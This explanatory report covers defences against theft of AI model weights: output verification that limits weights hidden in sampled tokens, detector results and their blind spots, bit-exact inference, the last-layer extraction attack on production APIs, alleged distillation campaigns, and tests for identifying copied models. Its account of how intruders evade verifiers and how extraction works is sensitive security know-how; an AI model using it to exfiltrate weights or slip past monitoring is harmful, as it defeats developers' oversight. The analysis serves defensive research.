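Here σ is the assumed size of the errors, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A gap of zero gives a score of log ½, about −0.69, and larger gaps give lower scores. With σ set to 1 and a cutoff of −5, the verifier accepts gaps of up to about 3.5.

The defender chooses the cutoff by scoring traffic known to be honest. The developers used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. If 1% of the honest tokens score below the cutoff, the false-positive rate is 1%. A more lenient cutoff causes fewer false alarms but leaves an intruder more tokens to choose from.

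With one Qwen model, the score gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the most suspicious value possible, so the developers added a second test based on how highly the model rated the token before the random bonus. In their main results, a token that fails the likelihood test is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top eight choices and "dangerous" if it was not.

The choice of verifier also affects the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues found that allowing for several types of chip made the smallest changes to one model's sampling hard to detect. Using the same chips and software for serving and checking removed this difficulty.

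### A limit on hidden bits

An intruder can hide information only by choosing between tokens, and the verifier limits which tokens they can choose. If the verifier would accept N different tokens at a position, the intruder can hide at most log₂ N bits there without failing the check. One acceptable token allows no hidden bits, two allow one bit, and four allow two bits. If 98% of positions allow one token and 2% allow two, the average limit is 0.02 bits per token.

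This limit applies no matter how the intruder encodes the data, so the defender does not have to guess the method. But the limit depends on the prompts. The developers measured it on ordinary conversations, and they acknowledge that an intruder's partner might find prompts that produce more near-ties.

They tested two Llama models and two Qwen models, ranging from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report cutting the hidden capacity to less than 0.5% of the maximum while flagging fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. They say this slows a thief by a factor of more than 200. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly.

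The 200-fold figure overstates how much the defence would slow a realistic intruder. It is measured against a maximum of about 16 bits per token, which a server could reach only by sending arbitrary tokens, and a simple filter could catch the resulting gibberish. Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits, so an intruder who would otherwise hide one bit per token in readable text is slowed by about 12 times.

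The time needed to send a whole file is

days = bits in the file / (tokens per day × hidden bits per token)

For a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) and a service that sends 10¹¹ tokens a day:

| Hidden bits per token | Time to send the file |
|---|---|
| 16 (any token allowed) | 5 days |
| 1 | 80 days |
| 0.08 (the reported limit) | 1,000 days |
| 0.01 | 8,000 days, or about 22 years |

These times apply if the intruder controls every server and the partner can collect every answer. An intruder with a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long. An intruder who first compressed the file as far as Brown and colleagues did could finish in a little over two months at 0.08 bits per token.

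### Adding up evidence across answers

A false-positive rate of 0.01% per token gives a 500-token answer about a 5% chance of containing a false alarm. Lowering the cutoff to avoid these alarms would help a patient intruder who changes only a few tokens at a time. The defender needs to combine weak evidence from many answers, but false alarms also accumulate when the combined test is repeated. If a test with a 1% false-alarm rate is run 100 times on independent batches of honest traffic, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

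Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, keep a running evidence score that the defender can check after every answer. For each answer, the verifier records whether it contains a mismatch at a position where the two leading tokens were at least a set distance apart. Such a mismatch is harder to blame on rounding. Let A be 1 if the answer contains one and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the verifier multiplies it by

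1 + λ(A − q)

The number λ controls how strongly the score reacts. The verifier sets λ using only earlier answers, so λ cannot depend on the answer being scored.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 2. An answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If tampering raises the share of answers with wide mismatches to 50%, the score typically passes 200 after about 13 answers.

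On honest traffic, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. The chance that the gambler ever reaches £200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the game goes on. In general, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The researchers raise the alarm at 200, so this chance is at most 0.5%. They allow another 0.5% for the possibility that their estimate of q is too low. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if monitoring never stops.

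They average seven such scores, each with a different minimum distance. Counting every mismatch would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers in their tests contained at least one.

The estimate of q has to be cautious because it is based on only 125 honest answers. Under the formula, a kind of mismatch that never appeared in those answers still gets an assumed rate of about 5.6%. With 10,000 honest answers, that rate would be about 0.07%, so a company with plenty of trusted traffic could make the detector much more sensitive to rare mismatches.

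### What the detector caught

The researchers tested four models on 250 answers each. They drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from each test set, allowing repeats, and recorded when the alarm went off. No sequence of honest answers triggered it. But all 1,000 sequences for a model reuse the same 250 answers, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent tests would be.

Against an intruder who did not know the seed, the alarm went off in every sequence. The median time to detection was between 6 and 14 answers, depending on the model. An intruder who knows the seed can see where honest mismatches are likely and change tokens only there. The table gives the share of sequences in which the detector caught this stronger intruder within 250 answers, with the hidden bits per token in brackets:

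| Model | Lowest rate tested | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A rounding difference may change which sub-networks a token passes through. Even with no hidden data, these two models produced three to four times as many mismatches per token as the others, which made an intruder's hidden data harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design causes the difference.

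Watching for longer would not necessarily catch the missed cases, because the score does not grow if tampering never pushes the mismatches above the assumed honest rate. At 0.03 bits per token and 10¹¹ tokens a day, the terabyte file would still take about seven years to send. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length in the Qwen test. A company therefore can't rely on this detector to protect the key to an encrypted copy of its weights.

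The researchers also tested the November 2025 classification by raising an alarm at the first token it labeled "dangerous". This rule missed every sequence from the intruder without the seed, because that intruder's changes stayed among the model's top choices and were labeled only "suspicious". It also raised false alarms on nearly every honest sequence. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the classification's developers never proposed this rule and had left open how to combine results across tokens.

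### Removing the rounding differences

If honest answers always matched exactly when recomputed, an intruder could not disguise hidden weights as rounding differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard software usually gives identical results when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together are the same. The number of requests changes constantly, but a server can record it as one extra number each time it runs the model. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

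The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a small model, and one covered a complete pass through it, so the program is still far from being able to check a commercial service.

Another approach uses software that gives the same result regardless of how many requests the server handles at once. One version reduced how much text a server could process by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek says its own version has little overhead. Even if the results were perfectly repeatable, the company would need trusted records and a verifier to compare them.

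### What the defender has to trust

Both methods fail if the intruder also controls the verifier. The verifier's software can be simpler than a commercial server's and change less often, which makes the verifier easier to secure. But it also holds a copy of the weights, so it could become another route for theft. It only needs to send out verdicts, so the company can give it a very low egress cap.

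The company also has to prevent an intruder from choosing the seeds, because the intruder could hide information in the choice and the answers would still pass the check. Keeping the seeds secret as well gives much better detection, as the results above show, but the sampler then has to run somewhere the intruder can't reach. Companies can also withhold the model's token probabilities from customers, since the partner needed them in the attacks tested. Anthropic's interface does not provide them. An intruder could still use a slower method that needs only the text.

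Finally, the records must contain everything that left the server, exactly as it left. Otherwise, an intruder could send one answer and record another, or hide data in the timing of messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would tap every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would record a digital fingerprint of all the traffic and remove variations in timing and message headers that could carry hidden data. The researchers designed it to check compliance with international agreements. They have not built it, but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

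The running evidence score must be calibrated on honest answers collected before any break-in, from the same model, equipment and mix of prompts as the traffic it monitors. A software update or a change in what customers ask may require recalibration. The test server handled one request at a time, so a busy commercial server could produce more mismatches in honest answers.

### Cost and use

Checking takes little computing power because the verifier needs only a sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, checking 12,460 answers at random gives a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them. A service that sends 10¹¹ tokens a day in answers of 500 tokens would need to check about one in 16,000 of its daily answers. The developers of the November 2025 defence estimate that one chip for checking would be enough for about 200,000 chips serving customers. This estimate leaves out the cost of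 storing the records, which would contain customers' private conversations and need protection.

Many commercial services would also have to adapt the method because they speed up their models by having a smaller model draft several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions of this technique accept any sufficiently likely token, which would give an intruder more tokens to choose from when hiding weights.

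The published work doesn't name any company that uses either method on live traffic. The developers of the November 2025 defence thank a colleague for lessons from implementing it in "real-world settings", but don't say where. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored the work on both methods, so at least one leading AI company has taken an interest.

A company might also adopt the checks because they can reveal software faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

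## Copying a model through its public interface, and how that is noticed

A customer can partly copy a model by sending it questions, without breaking into anything. One method, model extraction, is to work out some of the model's own weights from its answers. Another, distillation, is to train a new model on those answers. The new model could be a tenth of the size and have a quite different design.

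The weights file stays where it is in both cases, so read logs and egress caps don't help. The company has to look at who its customers are and what they are asking.

### Recovering one layer

A language model's last layer turns a list of h numbers, which summarises the text so far, into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplication and addition alone:

scores = W × s

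Here s is the list of h numbers, and W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. The vocabulary size, l, is much larger than h. In one Llama model, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues exploited this mismatch in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Suppose a toy model has h = 2 and l = 5. Each prompt produces five scores, all computed from two numbers. After two unrelated prompts, the scores for any further prompt are a weighted sum of the first two sets, so an observer can infer that h is 2. With more than h prompts, an observer can find the width (h) of a real model in the same way, then solve for W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

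OpenAI and Google did not show customers all the scores. They did show the probabilities of the few likeliest tokens, and they let customers add a bonus to any token to make it more likely. The researchers used the bonuses to bring hidden tokens into view a few at a time. OpenAI had approved the tests, and it confirmed that all five widths were correct:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
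|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

One layer is a small part of a model. In the Llama example, W has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the weights if the model is the 65-billion-parameter version.

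The method stops at the last layer because earlier layers also contain steps that are not simple sums, so the scores reveal their weights less directly. Older methods can recover entire networks, but only small ones of a simple type. They change the input by tiny amounts and measure how the output changes, whereas a language model accepts only whole tokens. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond a single layer, and said they did not expect to steal a whole production model bit for bit.

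After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The least disruptive fix is probably to stop customers from using bonuses and seeing probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bonuses would hinder the attack more, but honest developers use them to control a model's wording. Adding noise to the scores is another defense, but it makes them less useful to everybody.

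### The campaigns that developers describe

Distillation needs only ordinary answers, so none of these fixes stops it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, according to iTnews' *Anthropic alleges Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). An exchange here is one prompt and its answer.

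| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

The accused companies wanted different kinds of output from Claude. The most obvious way to use Claude's answers is to train a new model to imitate them. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which gives a model in training a score to improve on. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

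Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers to access it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI said it had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to the Taipei Times. The memo, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically, and that accounts associated with them had used outside routing services to disguise their source. Google found extraction attempts by researchers and private companies around the world, according to Google Cloud. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model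 reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google recognised the activity as it happened.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government had directed the companies.

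The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on answers from Claude Fable 5. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation.

Some details of the agencies' allegations need care. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 only that August. DeepSeek therefore cannot have trained the original R1 on GPT-5's answers, though it may have used them for a later version. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published itself, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own machines. MiniMax's alleged use of Claude Code for its own programming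 differs from training a model on the answers, even if it broke Anthropic's rules.

The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' complaints. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, and both compete with the companies named.

None of the six firms responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said on 9 September that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

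### Why one prompt is not enough

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt like those it saw in the campaigns, an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers could have written it. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill.

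Looking at one account at a time is not much better. The alleged Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts average about 26 a day per account, which one programmer could send in a morning. Some accounts were presumably much busier than others, but the average shows how easily a large campaign can stay under a per-account limit.

Judging prompts one at a time also produces many false alarms, because distillation prompts are rare, like one thief among 5,000 staff. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. Suppose the service handled 500 million requests a day, and a filter caught 90% of the distillation prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag about 576,000 distillation prompts and 5 million innocent ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

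Grouping accounts lets the company use even a very weak filter. Suppose the filter flags 1% of ordinary prompts and 1.2% of a reseller's, since the reseller mixes distillation with other traffic. With 1,150 prompts per account, the numbers are:

| Accounts examined together | Flags if ordinary | Flags if the reseller's | Random variation (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
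| 20 | 230 | 276 | 15 |
| 200 | 2,300 | 2,760 | 48 |

The difference is smaller than the random variation for one account, but almost ten times the random variation for 200 accounts together. This is because the difference grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

### Linking the accounts

The company therefore has to work out which accounts belong together before it looks at their prompts. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's alleged accounts through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. A shared payment card is strong evidence of a link, while a shared internet address is weaker evidence because a whole university may use one.

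Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) relays the agencies' list of warning signs, which include use around the clock with no idle periods, new subscriptions that hit their limits almost at once, and a single subscription with as much traffic as a large company. These signs catch a copier who uses each account as heavily as possible. The agencies say the Chinese companies did this by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. A copier who spreads the work across more accounts avoids these signs but leaves more links between accounts for investigators to find.

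Linked accounts may still be innocent. A company's staff may share a payment card and an office network, and an app built on Claude may send the same instructions with every request, day and night. Investigators have to ask whether the customer's declared business explains the pattern. An ordinary company would have little reason to sign up under hundreds of false identities, or to have Claude write out invented reasoning for answers the company already had.

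Identifying the organisation behind the accounts takes further evidence. Anthropic says that request metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and checked the timing against the company's published product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. This is fairly detailed for a public accusation, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the matches.

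### How well the detectors work

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in these attributions, but its February post gives no catch rate or false-positive rate for its detectors. Carlini and colleagues warn that detectors proposed for earlier kinds of model stealing are often vulnerable to attack.

Anthropic described its defences in February. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later and was 1.7 times the size of the other three combined, which is the closest thing to a public test of those defences. Anthropic may have found the campaign early and watched it for a while, as it did with MiniMax, but the account holders got 28.8 million answers either way.

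A company could estimate how much distillation its detectors miss by paying testers to run a small distillation campaign without telling the security team. To estimate false positives, it could fully investigate a random sample of the groups it had flagged. An auditor should ask for both figures, because a long list of banned accounts doesn't show how many were innocent or how many distilling accounts the company missed.

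### What the countermeasures cost honest users

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose accounts copiers had exploited most. A new company with few records may struggle to pass the stricter checks. A reseller can still pass on access from an account that a real person opened honestly, so the checks work best alongside monitoring after sign-up.

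Hiding a model's reasoning denies copiers some of the most valuable training material, but it also keeps honest users from seeing where an answer went wrong. The protection is incomplete, because copiers can still train on the answers and ask the model to invent a plausible chain of reasoning, as DeepSeek allegedly did.

The agencies' most contentious advice is to alter answers for suspected copiers without telling them. Some suggested changes are mild, such as varying the style or presenting correct information through a different line of reasoning. Others would leave the customer worse off, such as limiting how deeply the model reasons or switching the customer to a weaker model. If a provider with a million customers wrongly suspects 0.1% of them, 1,000 people could get worse answers and not know to complain. The Next Web makes the same objection.

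Secretly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers could fool innocent customers for longer than it fools real copiers. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such defences, which ordinary customers don't do. Asking a suspected customer for proof of identity, or suspending the account with a right of appeal, would warn a real copier sooner but would let an innocent customer put things right. The agencies do say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model has changed, since otherwise they could be testing the wrong model.

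A provider that adds controlled noise to all answers doesn't have to identify which users are copying the model. But the noise makes the model less accurate for everyone, which is hard to justify when copying accounts for a small share of the traffic.

Copiers divide their requests between developers, cloud services and resellers, and switch automatically when one route closes, so companies can see more of a campaign by sharing information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information on attempts that break their terms. Anthropic believes antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, makes this harder than it should be, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Sharing also creates a risk that one company's mistake could get an honest customer banned by all of them. Companies can reduce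 that risk by sharing the evidence, such as addresses and timing patterns, and letting each recipient reach its own conclusion.

### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

Distillation is itself routine. Anthropic says developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of building models with taking data without authorisation. In August, Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and disclosed that it had used distillation to train it. Some signatories would gain from a permissive rule. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who train models. But the signatories also called for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction, according to Caixin Global, so they and Anthropic disagree mainly about how broad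 a law should be.

Breach of contract is the simplest legal claim. The developers' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model, and Anthropic's terms also exclude users in China. But the customer who accepted the terms may be a reseller using a false name, which makes it hard to sue the company that trained on the answers.

US officials prefer to call this copying theft, and *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (Lyngaas) presents the agencies' allegations as theft of trade secrets. A trade secret has to be secret, so this is harder to establish for answers that a developer sells to millions of people than for reasoning that it deliberately hides. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough for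 a court to apply. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the US campaign as a new round of technology controls.

The developers' own record complicates their moral case against distillation. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, in one case for more than $3 billion, for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. Anthropic argues that this was fair use. One difference is that the Chinese companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and broke terms of service. But if distillation is wrong because of how those companies got the answers, a developer that trained on answers someone else had lawfully published would have done nothing comparable.

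### How much ability the copier gets

The accusers count exchanges, which are a poor measure of what the new model learned. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total about 29 billion tokens, a small share of the trillions that leading models train on. But developers typically use such answers in the last stages of training, where a fairly small amount of good material can change a model's behaviour a lot.

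The agencies say distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a more guarded claim from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

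MiniMax redirected half its traffic to the newest model within a day, which suggests that the accused companies find the answers useful. But copiers learn mostly about what they ask, and these campaigns concentrated on a few skills, such as coding and tool use. Anthropic says that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that distilling at this scale still takes advanced chips.

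Measuring how much the copied answers helped a model would require training it twice, with and without them, and comparing the results. The accused companies are best placed to do that and have little reason to publish the results. Outsiders can look for signs that one model learned from another, but even a clear match would not show how good the model would have been without the copied answers.

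## Establishing that a model found elsewhere is a copy

What an investigator can prove about a suspect model depends mostly on whether they have its weights. If someone has posted the weights online, or a court has ordered a company to hand them over, the investigator can compare them directly with the original model's. If the suspect model runs on somebody else's servers, the investigator can only send it questions and study the answers, which usually gives weaker evidence.

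### Exact copies

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from every bit of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method gives a 256-bit hash, so two different files practically never share one by accident. If the suspect file has the same hash as the developer's, it is an exact copy. The developer can also give the hash to a website that hosts models, which can search for the file without needing the original.

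Changing a single bit of a model's weights produces a completely different hash, so any edit, such as rounding the parameters, prevents a hash comparison from identifying the copy. Hashing each layer separately helps a little, because if someone retrains only a few layers, the hashes of the others still match.

### Similar numbers

The investigator can check for an edited copy by treating each model's weights as one long list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that different teams train from scratch normally score close to 0, even if they have the same design.

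Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got a score of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. They tested their tool, which combines cosine similarity with three other comparisons, on 15 public models whose makers had documented their origins. It correctly identified the parent of all 13 models whose parent was among the eight candidates. It made no false matches in the other 107 pairings, but that is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 3%.

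### Why shuffling a model gives a valid p-value

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate how often chance would produce a given similarity score, which the score alone doesn't show. The calculation needs only the two models being compared, so no new models have to be trained.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations that feed into the next step. Swapping any two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Because the units' starting numbers are random and standard training methods treat every position alike, a model trained from scratch is equally likely to end up with its units in any order.

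The basic test has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity of the two models, comparing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
2. Shuffle the first model's units at random and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 shuffled scores.
4. See where the original score ranks among all 100.

If the models are independent, the original order is effectively another random order, with a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. If someone built one model from the other, unit 5 in the first still resembles unit 5 in the second. Shuffling destroys that resemblance, so the original order scores highest. The p-value is the chance of ranking this high if the models are independent, here 1/100. With T shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/(T + 1).

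A faster version of the test does not need millions of shuffles. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether both units in each pair are in the same position. In a layer with only ten units, independent models would match in every position by chance about once in 3.6 million (10!) attempts. Real layers are far larger, and the test combines the results from all of them.

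The guarantee depends only on how the developer trained its own model, so the developer doesn't have to trust what the suspect model's owner says it did.

### Error rates on models of known ancestry

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. The faster tests gave related pairs p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, close to the smallest number ordinary software can represent.

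The investigator sets the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value cutoff. At 5%, about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs would be flagged as related by chance. At one in a billion, practically none would be, and the faster tests would still have detected every related pair. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. One of the 16 p-values they report for that pair was 0.027, which is about what chance predicts, but an accuser using a 5% cutoff could have called it a match.

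The exact tests can miss a copy if someone has deliberately rearranged it after training. A second test matches the units of one model with those of the other twice, using a different part of the layer each time, and checks whether the matches agree. The two parts should have to be rearranged together. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be, and it identified all the related pairs. It still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

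None of these tests detects distillation, because the new model inherits no weights.

### Secret prompts with fixed replies

A developer can prepare for theft by training its model to give fixed replies to secret prompts. To test whether another model is a copy, the developer sends it the prompts and counts how many replies match. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two such schemes. One uses eight prompts of random characters, and one match counts as proof. The other uses 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany, and requires a minimum number of matches.

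Suppose there are ten prompts, and an unrelated model gives each expected reply with probability 1/1,000. The chance of exactly five matches is

252 × (1/1,000)⁵ × (999/1,000)⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹³

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five prompts from ten. Six or more matches add almost nothing to this. The cutoff matters most when a developer searches many models. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories, according to Bin Adil and Aamir:

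| Matches required out of 10 | Chance for one unrelated model | False matches expected among 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 29,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 130 |
| 3 | 1 in 8.4 million | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 in 10¹³ | Less than one in a million |

A higher cutoff also misses more edited copies. If each planted reply has an 80% chance of surviving the copier's changes, a cutoff of five catches 99% of copies. If the chance is 50%, the same cutoff catches 62%, and if it is 30%, only 15%.

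The 1/1,000 figure is an assumption, which the developer should check by trying the prompts on many unrelated models. An unrelated model might well reply "Deutsch", for example. If the true probability were 1/50, five or more matches would occur about seven times in 10 million, and the search of Hugging Face would wrongly match about two models. The calculation also assumes that the ten replies are independent, which would be false if the secret list had leaked into public training data.

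The developer must also show that it chose the prompts before it saw the suspect model, since anyone can collect odd replies from a model afterwards and claim to have planted them. It can do this by depositing a hash of the list with a third party before releasing the model. The hash doesn't reveal the prompts, but a court can later use it to check that the list is unchanged.

### Models that answer alike

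Even if a model has no planted fingerprint, an investigator can compare how it and a suspected copy naturally answer questions. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers. The most common answers of 14 models matched those from up to three months earlier on 89% of questions, so these answers are fairly stable.

The study also found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Palmyra X5 comes from a company called Writer, which presents it as in-house work and hasn't said whether it started from another developer's model. The researchers caution that the match doesn't prove that either model derives from the other. Two models can answer alike because they share training data or because one was trained on the other's answers. Hidden instructions can also change the answers, and Writer's service bills for 243 tokens of input when the user asks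 a one-line question, which suggests that it adds such instructions.

Comparing answers can also miss a copy. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a known descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predicted words than two unrelated models did. Investigators can therefore treat a close match in answers as a reason to ask for the weights, but they can't rule out copying when the match is poor.

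### Watermarks that pass to a new model

A text watermark is a slight, secret bias in a model's choice of words. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which tokens in the vocabulary are favoured, and the model picks those a little more often. The developer tests a text by using the key to count its favoured tokens, as *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains.

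If a watermark favours half the vocabulary, 1,000 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 500 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 16. A count of 560 or more would occur by chance about once in 12,000 texts. A model trained on watermarked answers can pick up a weaker version of the bias. If 51% of its tokens were favoured ones, the bias would be too small to detect in 1,000 tokens. But 100,000 tokens would contain about 1,000 more favoured ones than expected, a difference of more than six standard deviations, which would occur by chance only once in billions of samples.

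This makes watermarks the main way to detect distillation by examining the copy itself. In *TextSeal* (2026), three watermarks carried over to a small model trained on marked text, and the strongest detection had a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. That test examined the new model's predictions directly, while the test in *Watermark Basins* (2026) needs only the model's answers. It flagged none of 50 models trained on unmarked text. Its power depended mostly on the share of training text that was marked, so a copier who mixes answers from several developers' models weakens each developer's evidence.

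A watermark can also reach a model through the grades it is trained on, which matters because DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers as well as write them. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) hid a watermark in an AI evaluator's scores and detected it in models trained on those scores. The paper also cites an August 2026 post by Anthropic on how Claude's text watermark works. Anthropic had described the alleged distillation campaigns before then, so the post's date doesn't show whether the answers those companies collected were watermarked.

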